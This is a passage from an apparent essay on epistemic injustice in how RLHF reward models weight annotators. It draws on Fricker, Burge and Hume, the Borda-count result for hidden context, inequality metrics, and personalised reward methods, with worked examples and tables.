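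It fits GPT-5.6 Luna less well. Arnold and colleagues think the model dismisses reports because developers trained it not to use race in its judgements. If so, the deficit comes from an attempt to prevent prejudice. Anderson could still object to the procedure, since it discards more of the reports from people described as Black.

Hermeneutical injustice, in Fricker's terms, occurs when a society lacks the shared concepts a group needs to make sense of an important experience or explain it to others. Suppose a learner sorts every comment under "helpful", "honest" or "harmless". If someone says she wants an assistant to show elders a particular kind of respect, the learner may record this under "helpful" as a preference for politeness. It treats her report as credible but loses her meaning, because it has no category for that kind of respect.

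Writers on language technology sometimes define testimonial injustice more broadly than Fricker does. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) includes cases where models systematically mistranslate what people write in non-dominant languages. That stretches Fricker's definition, because a model can mistranslate a speaker without giving her too little credibility. The distinction matters because better translation won't help someone whose words the learner interprets correctly but gives too little weight.

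A developer can look for the cause by having the learner restate what the speaker wants and asking her whether the restatement is right. A wrong restatement suggests that the learner misunderstood her. If she accepts the restatement but the learner's estimate barely changes, the learner is probably discounting what she says. If she rejects every version the learner can produce, it may lack the concept. This test can miss a misunderstanding, because models can misread an account they can restate fairly well, as Singh and colleagues' results suggest: having a model first rewrite a patient's account in clinical language roughly halved the accuracy gap.

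A learner that misreads someone's comments may also start to treat that person as unreliable. Suppose the member of group B who wrote "It might be nice" then chooses the shorter answer every time, even when the longer one is much better in other respects. If the learner took her comment as a sign of a weak preference, her choices will not fit that reading, and the learner may lower her β. She then suffers a credibility deficit because the learner misread her. Raising her β again would leave the misreading in place and make the learner more confident that her preference is weak.

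## Trusting everyone equally by default

A developer can avoid misjudging individual annotators by not assessing their credibility. The standard reward model uses the same β for every annotator and gives every answer the same weight, so a member of group B has as much credibility as a member of group A, however often she disagrees with the majority.

The standard model trusts everyone equally but not completely, since its choice formula allows for anyone sometimes picking the worse answer. A common β means only that the formula assumes the same error rate for everyone. However, the model can't respond to evidence that a particular person is careless or insincere. Philosophers have long argued about whether hearers may believe people without checking them.

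### Whether trust needs grounds

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought people have an innate tendency to believe what others tell them. According to *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, he held that this tendency is unlimited in children, who learn to resist it as they grow up.

Tyler Burge defends a related rule called the Acceptance Principle. Under this rule, a person may accept whatever someone presents to her as true, if she understands it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She doesn't need evidence that the speaker is reliable, just as she doesn't need to test her eyes before believing what she sees. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) sets out the principle in detail. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) explains Burge's argument for it, which is that an intelligible statement is a sign of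 a rational source. Occasional lies don't take away the hearer's right to believe people, just as occasional illusions don't take away her right to trust her eyes.

David Hume thought that trust in testimony has to be earned. Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* quotes his view that people rely on testimony because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. He still called reasoning from testimony common, useful and even necessary to human life (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could check alone whether reports usually match the facts. One person observes very little of what others tell her, and she has learned most of the facts she would check it against from other people.

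Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker) agrees in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that nobody can show independently that testimony in general is reliable. But she argues that a hearer needs to establish only that this speaker is sincere and competent about this statement. She rejects a blanket right to trust as "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

Elizabeth Fricker holds that a hearer must stay alert for signs that the speaker is lying or mistaken. If there are none, the hearer may take the speaker to be sincere and, on subjects that people nearly always get right, competent as well. Fricker calls this a default position within the task of assessing a speaker, which the hearer must still carry out.

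The standard reward model satisfies neither side, because it follows Burge's principle without the "unless" clause. It resembles Polyanna, a character Herbert takes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Polyanna believes a speaker she has no reason to doubt, but she would have believed the speaker even if she had an excellent reason for doubt.

But monitoring speakers may not help much. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) concludes from psychological research on lie detection that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. Herbert argues that most speakers are honest, so a hearer who believes people without monitoring them will usually end up with true beliefs. Both arguments are about ordinary testimony. Paid annotators may be less careful than people in conversation, so a developer can't assume that the same proportion of them deserve belief. But the lie-detection research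 is a good reason not to rely on hunches about who seems sincere.

Miranda Fricker takes a position between the two sides. She thinks good hearers don't need to reason about every speaker, because experience has trained them to perceive how credible people are. If they suspect that prejudice has lowered their estimate of a speaker's credibility, they should raise it to compensate. A fixed β can't make this correction because it doesn't depend on anything about the speaker.

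Her account also reveals a danger in that of Elizabeth Fricker, who accepts that hearers often respond to cues they can't identify and may be able to say little more than "I didn't like the look of him". Prejudice could easily produce such an impression without the hearer noticing. A developer who wants to monitor annotators therefore has a reason to write down what counts as a ground for doubt.

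### First-person authority

People usually have special authority about their own minds. If someone says she has a headache or dislikes long answers, others normally need a strong reason to contradict her. Philosophers call this first-person authority.

Elizabeth Fricker holds that a hearer may assume by default that people are competent to report their own tastes, as well as their names, where they work and what they had for breakfast. She adds that even someone who is notoriously inaccurate about other things can be right about whether she has a headache. So both sides of the debate about testimony would start by believing an annotator who says she prefers blunt answers, although Elizabeth Fricker would also watch for signs that something was wrong.

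She thinks this default is justified because people are in fact nearly always right about their own beliefs and tastes. Her opponents think people count as nearly always right because taking them at their word is part of what it means to attribute beliefs and tastes to them at all. If she is right, evidence can weaken the default. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues found that an annotator gave the same greeting very different scores, so a developer could trust "I prefer blunt answers" more than a precise rating of a greeting.

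People have first-person authority about what they want, but not about whether an answer will give it to them or about what other people want. InstructGPT's labellers mostly had to guess what users wanted, so those guesses didn't have that authority.

This limit is a problem for the standard reward model because its single set of scores makes every mark count as evidence about what everybody prefers. When seven members of group A mark the longer answer, their marks also count as evidence about group B's preferences, and together they outweigh group B's own three marks. The learner gives everyone equal credibility about group B's preferences, though group B should have more.

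### What equal weights do for group B

If all ten people have equal weight, 66% of the marks on the 40 disputed comparisons favour group A's answer. A reward model with β set to 1 turns a share p into a gap between the two scores of ln(p/(1 − p)). The table compares this gap with the gaps from other ways of weighting the same people:

| Comparisons and weighting | Share favouring group A's answer | Gap between the scores |
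|---|---|---|
| 60 agreed comparisons, equal weights | 90% | 2.20 |
| 40 disputed comparisons, equal weights | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40 disputed comparisons, agreement weights | 85% | 1.76 |
| 40 disputed comparisons, group A only | 90% | 2.20 |

With equal weights, the gap on disputed comparisons is less than a third of the gap on agreed ones, so the scores still contain a trace of the disagreement, but agreement weights remove most of that trace.

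But group A's answer still scores higher on all 40. A gap of 0.66 could also mean that all ten people mildly prefer that answer, and the scores alone don't show which is true. The model predicts that everyone will choose group A's answer 66% of the time, which is 24 percentage points too low for group A and 56 too high for group B.

The next stage of training can remove even the trace. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, the best the language model can do is to multiply its original odds between two answers by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If it was equally likely to give either answer at the start, it gives group B's preferred answer this often afterwards:

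| Strength of the penalty (τ) | Equal weights | Agreement weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Practically never |

Equal weights are therefore better for group B than agreement weights, but the difference nearly disappears when the penalty is weak. A gap of 0.66 is then enough to make the system give group A's answer almost every time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

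The example involves separate pairs of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied what happens when a standard reward model ranks many answers and the people comparing them want different things.

"Distributional Preference Learning" uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is, what she thinks the instructions mean, and random lapses of judgement. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant that advises high school students on applying to college. It asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most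 users and much worse for the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers:

1. Take one answer and compare it with each of the others.
2. For each comparison, find the share of people who prefer it.
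3. Average these shares.
4. Rank the answers by their averages.

This is the same as majority rule when there are two answers, but may differ when there are more. Suppose the ten people compare four answers to one request and always mark the one they prefer. From best to worst, the seven members of group A rank the answers 1, 2, 3, 4, and the three members of group B rank them 2, 3, 4, 1.

| Answer | Preferred to answer 1 | Preferred to answer 2 | Preferred to answer 3 | Preferred to answer 4 | Average |
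|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | – | 100% | 43% |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 0% | – | 10% |

Answer 1 beats each of the others by seven votes to three, so it is the Condorcet winner. But answer 2 has the highest Borda count, so the reward model scores it highest. This result suits group B, and answer 2 is also group A's second choice, so many people would consider it a fair compromise. But if the developer hadn't generated answers 3 and 4, answer 1 would have won. A minority may gain or lose depending on which other answers the developer happens to include.

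The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the result and reports Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can give a vast number of related answers. Developers also change the model while they collect data. The Borda count therefore only approximates how real systems combine people's preferences.

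### What comparisons leave out

A Borda count also leaves out much of how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant reduces each high-income student's benefit by 1 unit and increases each low-income student's by 10. If 80% of students have high incomes, mentioning it benefits students by 1.2 units on average. But 80% of the choices favor not mentioning it, so the reward model scores mentioning it lower.

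Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always avoid this by learning from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. However, a standard reward model does rank answers by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. The ten-person example doesn't meet this condition, because the groups differ on only some comparisons.

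People's answers can reflect how strongly they feel if they make fewer mistakes when they care more. But the effect is small. Even if members of group B cared so much about the 40 disputed comparisons that they never made a mistake on them, the gap would fall only from 0.66 to 0.53. On the other hand, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

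They propose that the reward model learn a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A developer can take a wide spread as a sign that hidden context matters for that answer. This is an improvement, but if two answers are compared only with each other and one is preferred 66% of the time, the cause could be either a small average gap or a large spread. The method can tell which only by learning from other comparisons. A wide spread also doesn't show whether people disagreed or were careless, because both count as hidden context.

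### Who equal trust leaves out

Equal weights can't help people who never entered the pool. If a screening test has already removed group B, the gap on the disputed comparisons is 2.20, the same as on the agreed ones. The college adviser has a milder version of this problem, because the company asks its existing customers, who are mostly well off.

Even within the pool, weighting each answer equally gives more weight to people who answer more. In one early group at Anthropic, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. If each member of group A answers all 100 comparisons and each member of group B answers only 30, group B's share of the answers falls from 30% to 11%, and the gap on the disputed comparisons rises from 0.66 to 1.44.

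People can also apply reasons for doubt unequally. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* points out that people learn when to stop trusting others, and that we have no grounds to assume they all learn the same reasons. One member of a developer's staff may be suspicious of fast answers, another of bad spelling, and a third of opinions she finds odd.

A single rule can still treat people unequally if the developer applies it only to some of them. Suppose there are 700 careful annotators from group A and 300 from group B, and a test for carelessness wrongly fails 10% of careful people. The developer tests only those who often disagree with the majority, which in this case means everyone in group B and nobody in group A. Removing the 30 people who fail lowers group B's share of the annotators from 30% to about 28%. The loss is small, but it falls entirely on group B and grows if the developer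 repeats the procedure.

Finally, the outcome can go against group B even when its members are believed. Under equal weights, they have no credibility deficit relative to group A, so they suffer no testimonial injustice by Miranda Fricker's definition. They might suffer one on José Medina's view, which treats credibility as comparative, because the learner relies on group A's answers to decide what group B wants. If the pool has what Coyne calls authority, group B may have been fairly outvoted.

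Majority rule is easiest to defend when everyone must live with a single outcome. A company may need one policy on whether its assistant explains how to make explosives, but it rarely needs one on bluntness, since the assistant can be blunt with some people and gentle with others. If the 40 disputed comparisons are about traits like bluntness, settling them by vote denies group B something it could have had with little harm to group A.

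### Spam and strategic answers

Some annotators don't deserve default trust. Suppose five people who click at random join the ten. With equal weights, the gap on agreed comparisons falls from 2.20 to 1.19, and on disputed ones from 0.66 to 0.43. The scores are less accurate, but with enough data the order of the answers stays the same.

Careless people do more damage when they share a habit. If the five newcomers always click on the longer answer without reading, they can't overturn the agreed comparisons, where they lose by nine votes to six on average. But in disputed comparisons, their votes are enough to make group B's longer answer beat group A's shorter one, by 8.4 votes to 6.6 on average. When the longer answer is group A's, they add to its lead.

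This is a good reason to add Burge's "unless" back to the reward model, but not a reason to weight people by agreement. A developer can catch careless people by repeating comparisons or including obvious factual errors, neither of which tests anyone's values.

Dishonest answers are harder to catch. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters under a Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with four answers, answer 2 won although group A preferred answer 1. If two members of group A pretend that answer 2 is the worst of the four, its average falls from 77% to 63%, and answer 1 wins with 70%. Both members would pass any test of attention and give the same answers if asked again.

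To do this, an annotator has to know a good deal, including how the others are likely to answer and how the developer will combine the results. A developer can make this harder by assigning comparisons at random and limiting how many each person answers. Distrusting people who disagree would give them a different incentive to lie, whereas a member of group B who tells the truth keeps her influence under equal weights.

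### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People can also sincerely and accurately report preferences that result from hardship. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such cases to the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little, so that their satisfaction is a bad measure of how well they are doing.

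In the college example, a low-income student may have decided years ago that university isn't for people like her. When the assistant asks whether she wants to read about the Pell Grant, she says no. Believing her and acting on her answer could help keep her from going.

This is a serious objection to giving people whatever they say they want, but it isn't a good reason to lower her β. Her report is true, and discounting it would make the learner rely more on other people's answers, which in this pool come mostly from wealthier students who don't want to read about the grant either. A low β also can't recover what she would have wanted under better conditions.

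It makes more sense to tell her what the grant pays for and ask again. If she changes her mind, the developer has learned something that no weighting could reveal. If she still says no, the developer has much less reason to overrule her. The same test should apply to rich people, whose preferences also adapt to what they are used to. A developer who looks for adaptive preferences only among the poor would give them less credibility on the subject they know best, which is close to what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

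### The cost of overestimating rationality

Another objection concerns how high the common β should be. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that learners do badly when they overestimate how rational people are. Their work predates today's large reward models. In most of their tests, simulated people in a small grid world gave a learner demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or a signal to stop. The learner used this feedback to choose among 1,000 possible sets of values.

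One learner assumed a β of 1. Another estimated β first, by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursued it. When people were very noisy, the second learner did much better than the first, and nearly as well as one given the true β. Setting β too low did much less harm than setting it too high.

Suppose two options differ in score by 1 and someone picks the worse one by mistake. Under the true values, a learner with β = 1 expects this 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% for β = 5 and 0.005% for β = 10. The higher β is, the more strongly a single mistake counts against the true values. But if people never make mistakes, the true values fit their choices as well as any others do, whichever β the learner uses.

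Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases. Estimating β helped with people who cared too much about immediate rewards, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. In a study of seven real users, estimating β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, where the users made few mistakes.

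These results support setting β cautiously, but not setting it lower for some groups than for others. They matter less for a standard reward model, which learns from comparisons and can make up for a high β by shrinking its scores. The exception is when something else, such as a penalty on large scores, fixes the scale.

The calibration method may help group B more than the warning about high β does. Ghosal and colleagues measured how well people pursued a goal that the researchers had assigned, so a person's own values didn't affect her result. A developer could describe a fictional customer's tastes to all ten people and ask them to pick the answers that customer would prefer. If both groups understand the description equally well, both should score about 90%. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt an assigned goal, and people may also judge more carefully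 for themselves than for somebody fictional. But the test measures carelessness without assuming that group A's values are correct.

### Equal rules for doubt

A defensible default would start everyone with the same β and change it only for reasons that apply to everyone. Elizabeth Fricker's account helps identify these reasons. She argues that a hearer should separate how trustworthy the speaker is from how likely the statement is on other evidence. If a friend reports something incredible, the hearer has to weigh her trust in the friend against the other evidence. She shouldn't also treat the strangeness of the claim as a sign that the friend is unreliable, because that would count the same evidence twice.

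Agreement weights break Elizabeth Fricker's rule because they lower the credibility of group B's members for giving answers that differ from the majority's. Under the rule, the majority's answers could be evidence about what most people want, but they couldn't by themselves show that a member of group B had misreported what she wants.

She also distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that merely raise the question. A developer could draw the same distinction among annotators. An annotator who always chooses the left-hand answer, even after the developer swaps the answers, has given good evidence that she isn't reading. Unusual preferences raise a question at most, and the developer can answer it by asking the annotator to explain a few choices. The developer should also ask some annotators with common preferences to explain theirs, since they may agree with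 the majority without having read anything.

The developer would need to write down the grounds for doubt before seeing whose answers they exclude, and check everyone or a random sample instead of only the people who stand out. Doubt about a particular answer should affect only that answer, not the person's whole record. Annotators should also have a chance to correct the developer, who may have misread them.

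Such rules cost money, because the developer has to test many people who turn out to be careful. They can also disadvantage one group even though they apply to everyone. A test written in group A's first language may fail careful members of group B, so the developer would have to offer it in both languages or make sure it measures attention rather than vocabulary.

Under these rules, everyone in the ten-person example would keep the same β because all ten report equally well. The gap on the disputed comparisons would still be 0.66 in group A's favour unless the developer gave group B its own scores.

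## Measuring and correcting unequal treatment of people's reports

Giving everyone the same β does not make a reward model equally accurate for everyone. In the ten-person example with equal weights, members of group A choose the model's higher-scored answer 90% of the time, while members of group B choose it only 58% of the time. Developers can measure such gaps, and several research groups have recently tried to close them.

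### How a high average hides poor accuracy

Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, adapted measures of income inequality to models that predict preferences. They start with each person's error, such as the share of her choices that the model gets wrong. The average error measures the model's efficiency. The largest error measures its equality, following the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off.

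Their other measures describe how the errors are spread. The table applies them to the ten-person example, using errors (10% for group A and 42% for group B) and then accuracies (90% and 58%):

| Measure | Definition | From errors | From accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean over people | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Maximal gap | Highest value minus lowest | 32 points | 32 points |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the average | 14.7 points | 14.7 points |
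| Gini coefficient | Average difference between two people, divided by twice the mean | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Generalised entropy (α = 0) | Average of ln(mean ÷ person's value) | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Atkinson index (ε = ∞) | 1 − lowest value ÷ mean | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Kuznets ratio | Total for the top 20% ÷ total for the bottom 20% | 4.2 | 1.6 |

The model does little better than a coin toss for three of the ten people, yet its average accuracy is a respectable-sounding 80%. A smaller group would lower the average even less. If group B were one person in a hundred, the average would be nearly 90%.

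The same model looks much more unequal when the measures use errors than when they use accuracies. The lowest value in the Atkinson index belongs to the best-served person when the index uses errors, but to the worst-served person when it uses accuracies. Gowaikar and colleagues define the measures on errors but report some results from accuracies, so readers need to check which one a figure uses.

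One of the three tasks tested used the Pick-a-Pic dataset, in which people choose between two AI-generated images. PickScore, a model trained on these choices, had an average accuracy of 65.4% for people with more than 20 test comparisons, but its accuracy differed by 92 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served people. The Atkinson index was 0.95, which implies an accuracy of about 3% for the worst-served person. Someone who chose at random would match the model about half the time, so this person either had consistently opposite tastes or did the task in some unusual way.

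Chance explains part of the spread in accuracy. With 20 comparisons each, people's accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 11 points even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. The actual standard deviation was 18.5 points. Training on Pick-a-Pic raised average accuracy from 51.3% and lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.11 to 0.08, but the largest gap stayed at 92 points.

The other two tasks come from an earlier version of the paper, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024). In one, 22 people from diverse backgrounds compared street views of Montreal on 35 criteria, such as how inviting a place looked. The model's accuracy was between 50% and 52% whichever training method the researchers used, and the largest gap in accuracy between two people was about 7 points. Accuracy was therefore fairly equal across people, but for everyone it was about as low as guessing. Giving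 the model information about who was answering did not help.

In the remaining task, a model predicted how 1,000 people would rate 100 jokes. The researchers chose people with very different tastes who had rated every joke, so differences in the amount of data can't explain the results. They compared ways of rescaling the ratings before training:

| Rescaling method | Average squared error | Largest gap | Gini coefficient | Kuznets ratio |
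|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
| Min–max | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
| Mehestan | 0.89 | 2.19 | 0.10 | 2.8 |

Mehestan scaling, which accounts for everyone's voting patterns, looks fairest by the Gini coefficient and the Kuznets ratio, but its average error was more than three times that of the other methods. Its Atkinson index of 0.67 implies an error of about 0.29 for the best-served person, which is worse than the average under the other methods. This comparison is rough because rescaling also changes the units of the error. Still, a model can become more equal by serving everyone worse, so developers have to check accuracy alongside these measures.

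The published Gini coefficients also seem to be about half what the formula would give for the reported standard deviations. This may be because the paper describes the coefficient as the area between two curves, whereas the usual definition is twice that area. Doubling the coefficients wouldn't change the ranking of the methods.

### Inequality and shortfall

Gowaikar and colleagues treat unequal accuracy as a sign of possible epistemic injustice. It is a good reason to investigate, but low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model has failed a person. If group B's members shared group A's values and reported them with 58% accuracy, no model could predict their answers more than 58% of the time. If they instead report their own values with 90% accuracy, the model's 58% accuracy is 32 points below what is possible.

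Asking the same questions again can distinguish these cases, because faithful reporters give the same answer far more often than people with 58% accuracy would. A developer can therefore compare the model's accuracy for each person with the maximum implied by that person's consistency. This check would still miss a steady bias, as would any test based only on choices.

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, build a general framework on shortfalls of this kind. They define an epistemic deficit as

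Δ = |I* − I|

where I* is the ideal condition and I is the actual one. For testimonial injustice, I* is the speaker's reliability and I is the credibility she receives. If a learner rates group B's reliability at 58% when it is really 90%, each member has a deficit of 0.32.

Measuring inequality and measuring shortfall can lead to opposite conclusions:

| Situation | Inequality between the groups | Shortfall |
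|---|---|---|
| Group B is 90% reliable, and the learner rates it at 58% | Yes | 0.32 for group B |
| Group B is 58% reliable, and the learner rates it at 58% | Yes | None |
| Everyone is 90% reliable, and the learner rates everyone at 58% | No | 0.32 for everyone |

The shortfall measure is closer to Fricker's account, which allows unequal credibility when people differ in reliability. But because the formula takes an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish overrating from underrating. Someone who should be rated at 90% has the same Δ whether the learner rates them at 99% or 81%. Quaresmini and colleagues accept that giving one person too much credibility can cause another to get too little when attention is scarce, but they leave a model of this to future work.

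They also apply inequality indices, including the Gini and Atkinson, to how a system distributes credibility or the chance of being heard. If a developer applied these indices to raw credibility, trusting careless annotators less than careful ones would count as unfair. Applying them to the credibility shortfalls avoids this problem.

Quaresmini and colleagues count a deficit as an injustice only when it is systematic and structured by identity prejudice, and even then they think the number captures only part of the wrong. They also warn that a poor proxy can hide the harm it is supposed to measure. Reliability is hard to measure by proxy, because a developer who estimates I* by agreement with the majority would find no deficit for group B.

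### Giving group B its own scores

A learner can remove group B's deficit by estimating separate values for the two groups. Log loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts people's choices. It is the average, over all answers, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A model that gives every option a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

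| Model | Log loss for group A | Log loss for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's scores for everyone, with a β of 0.32 for group B | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Shared scores with equal weights | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Separate scores for each group | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The learner that treats group B's disagreement as noise predicts group B's answers hardly better than a coin toss. With separate scores for each group, group B's log loss falls from 0.68 to 0.33, and the remaining loss comes from slips that no model could predict. Group B's answers now match its scores 90% of the time, so the learner's estimate of their reliability rises from 58% to 90%. Predictions for group A get no worse, and are slightly better than under equal weights because group B's answers no longer affect group A's scores.

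These figures assume that the learner has enough answers to estimate what group B wants. Whether it does depends on how it represents values. If it keeps a separate score for every answer to every question, the 40 disputed comparisons provide no information about a new one. It could also perfectly fit the choices of a person who clicks at random, by giving higher scores to the answers she clicked, and would then rate her as fully reliable.

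Describing values with a few features avoids both problems. If all 40 disputes are about bluntness, the learner has to estimate only one number, group B's taste for bluntness, and the group's three members give 120 answers about it. If someone clicked at random, no value of that number would explain her choices, and the learner would predict her new answers correctly only about half the time. But the features have to include what the group cares about. A learner that describes answers only by length and accuracy couldn't represent a wish for gentleness, and would again treat group B's disagreement as noise.

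Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give a mathematical bound on the error in a group's estimated values. With other things equal, it grows roughly in proportion to

√(d/N)

where d is the number of features and N is the number of answers from the group. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many answers. If everyone answers equally often, the bound for group B is about 1.5 times the bound for group A.

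One method learns a small set of traits from everyone's answers, then uses each group's own answers only to estimate how much that group cares about each trait. Small groups benefit because the larger group's answers help identify a trait such as bluntness, even if the groups disagree about whether they like it. A trait that matters only to a small group may still be hard to find.

Learners often deal with scarce data by starting from the majority's values, which can hide how a small group differs. Suppose a learner gives the majority's view of bluntness the weight of 20 answers, 18 of them favouring blunt answers, while group B chooses blunt answers only 10% of the time. After 5 answers from group B, the learner still estimates that the group prefers blunt answers 74% of the time. The estimate falls to 50% after 20 answers and 21% after 120. The learner does not get the direction of group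 B's preference right until the group has given more than 20 answers.

### Results from personalised reward models

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found that personalised models can have this problem in practice. They adapted two datasets so that a minority of users had uncommon preferences. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. In DSP, three minority types each made up 5% of users, and two majority types made up 25% and 60%.

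PAFO first trains one personalised model on everyone's answers. It then makes a specialist for each minority group by training a copy of that model further on the group's answers. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the score gaps that each person's specialist would give, while continuing to learn from the original choices. The developer needs group labels only during training.

The table shows how often each model predicted people's choices correctly:

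| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard shared reward | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| GPO (personalised) | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight for minorities | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |
| Minority specialist alone | 87% | 74% | 83% | 49% |

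On DSP, the standard model had an overall accuracy of 72%, but it predicted minority users' choices less accurately than chance. Personalisation did not reliably solve this, and on Personal-LLM, GPO did much worse for minority users than the shared reward did. PAFO improved on P-RLHF for both groups in both datasets, but for minority users its single model was still below the specialists, by about 8 points on DSP and about 12 on Personal-LLM. Combining the specialists into one model therefore lost some of what they had learned about minority users.

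Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier fairness methods help one group at another's expense. Extra weight did this on DSP, where the majority's accuracy fell by 2 points, but it helped both groups on Personal-LLM. The main results have no margins of error, so differences of one or two points may not mean much. The researchers also constructed the groups for the test, so it is unclear how well PAFO would serve real social groups.

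*P-GenRM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on the PRISM dataset. Its personalised model averaged 65.32% accuracy over all samples and 65.21% when each group of similar users counted equally. Small groups therefore did about as well as large ones on average. Accuracy still varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the similar averages don't rule out poor accuracy for one small group.

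*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts a global reward model to groups with little data by training it further only on the comparisons where the minority's answer differs from the model's. According to the paper, this filtering removes generic preferences and leaves between a third and a half of the data.

In the ten-person example, the filter would keep 42 of every 100 answers from a member of group B: 36 sincere answers to disputed comparisons and 6 mistakes on shared ones. It would discard the 54 answers that correctly report what both groups want, so the extra training on shared comparisons would use only mistakes. Starting from the global model may limit the damage, but a developer should keep some of the ordinary agreements as a safeguard.

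### Extra weight and the worst-off group

Raising a group's weight is simpler than fitting separate scores. If the developer counts each answer from group B seven thirds as much as one from group A, the two groups have equal influence, so the weighted answers to the disputed comparisons split evenly and the gap between the scores falls to zero. The log loss is then 0.47 for both groups, which is better for group B and worse for group A than when every answer has equal weight. A larger weight would put group A in group B's position, because a single set of scores cannot favour both answers.

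*RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, describes group-robust direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights automatically. During training, it gives more weight to whichever groups the model predicts worst, so it minimises the largest group loss instead of the average. In the ten-person example, this leads to the same even split.

Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest average reward. If each person gains one unit from an answer she prefers and nothing from the other, the results over the 100 comparisons are:

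| Policy | Each member of group A | Each member of group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | 100 | 60 | 88 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Give each person the answer her group prefers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the worst-off rule, the system follows each group's preference on half the disputed comparisons, however small group B is. That may be a fair compromise when everyone must share one policy, but when the system can answer people differently, the rule overrides some of group A's preferences for no good reason.

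MaxMin-RLHF also requires knowing which group is worst off, and comparisons alone can't establish that. The choice formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to all of group B's scores changes none of the predictions. But it could stop group B from counting as the worst off. The developer therefore has to decide how to compare satisfaction between groups.

A rule that favours the worst-off group, such as MaxMin-RLHF, works only if the learner knows what that group wants. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF treated the groups almost equally only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the population. With a smaller minority, the estimate of that group's reward was too inaccurate to guide training. They report that learning from traits the groups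 share raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, across tasks including mathematics and dialogue.

### Stereotyping, sensitive data and bad faith

Separate scores for social groups can stereotype people. A member of group B who shares group A's values would now get predictions based on what the rest of her group wants, and these would match her answers only 58% of the time. The problem would then affect the group's dissenting members instead of the group as a whole.

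A learner can treat the group's scores as a first guess about each person and correct that guess with a few well-chosen questions. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a person wants what group B wants. Each time she chooses group A's answer on a disputed comparison, the odds in favour of group A's values are multiplied by nine. One such answer makes the odds even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 in favour of group A's values. Under shared scores, she needed about nine answers to be believed, and a newcomer with group B's values could never be believed. Developers can also define groups by people's answers instead of their identities, as Zhao and colleagues do.

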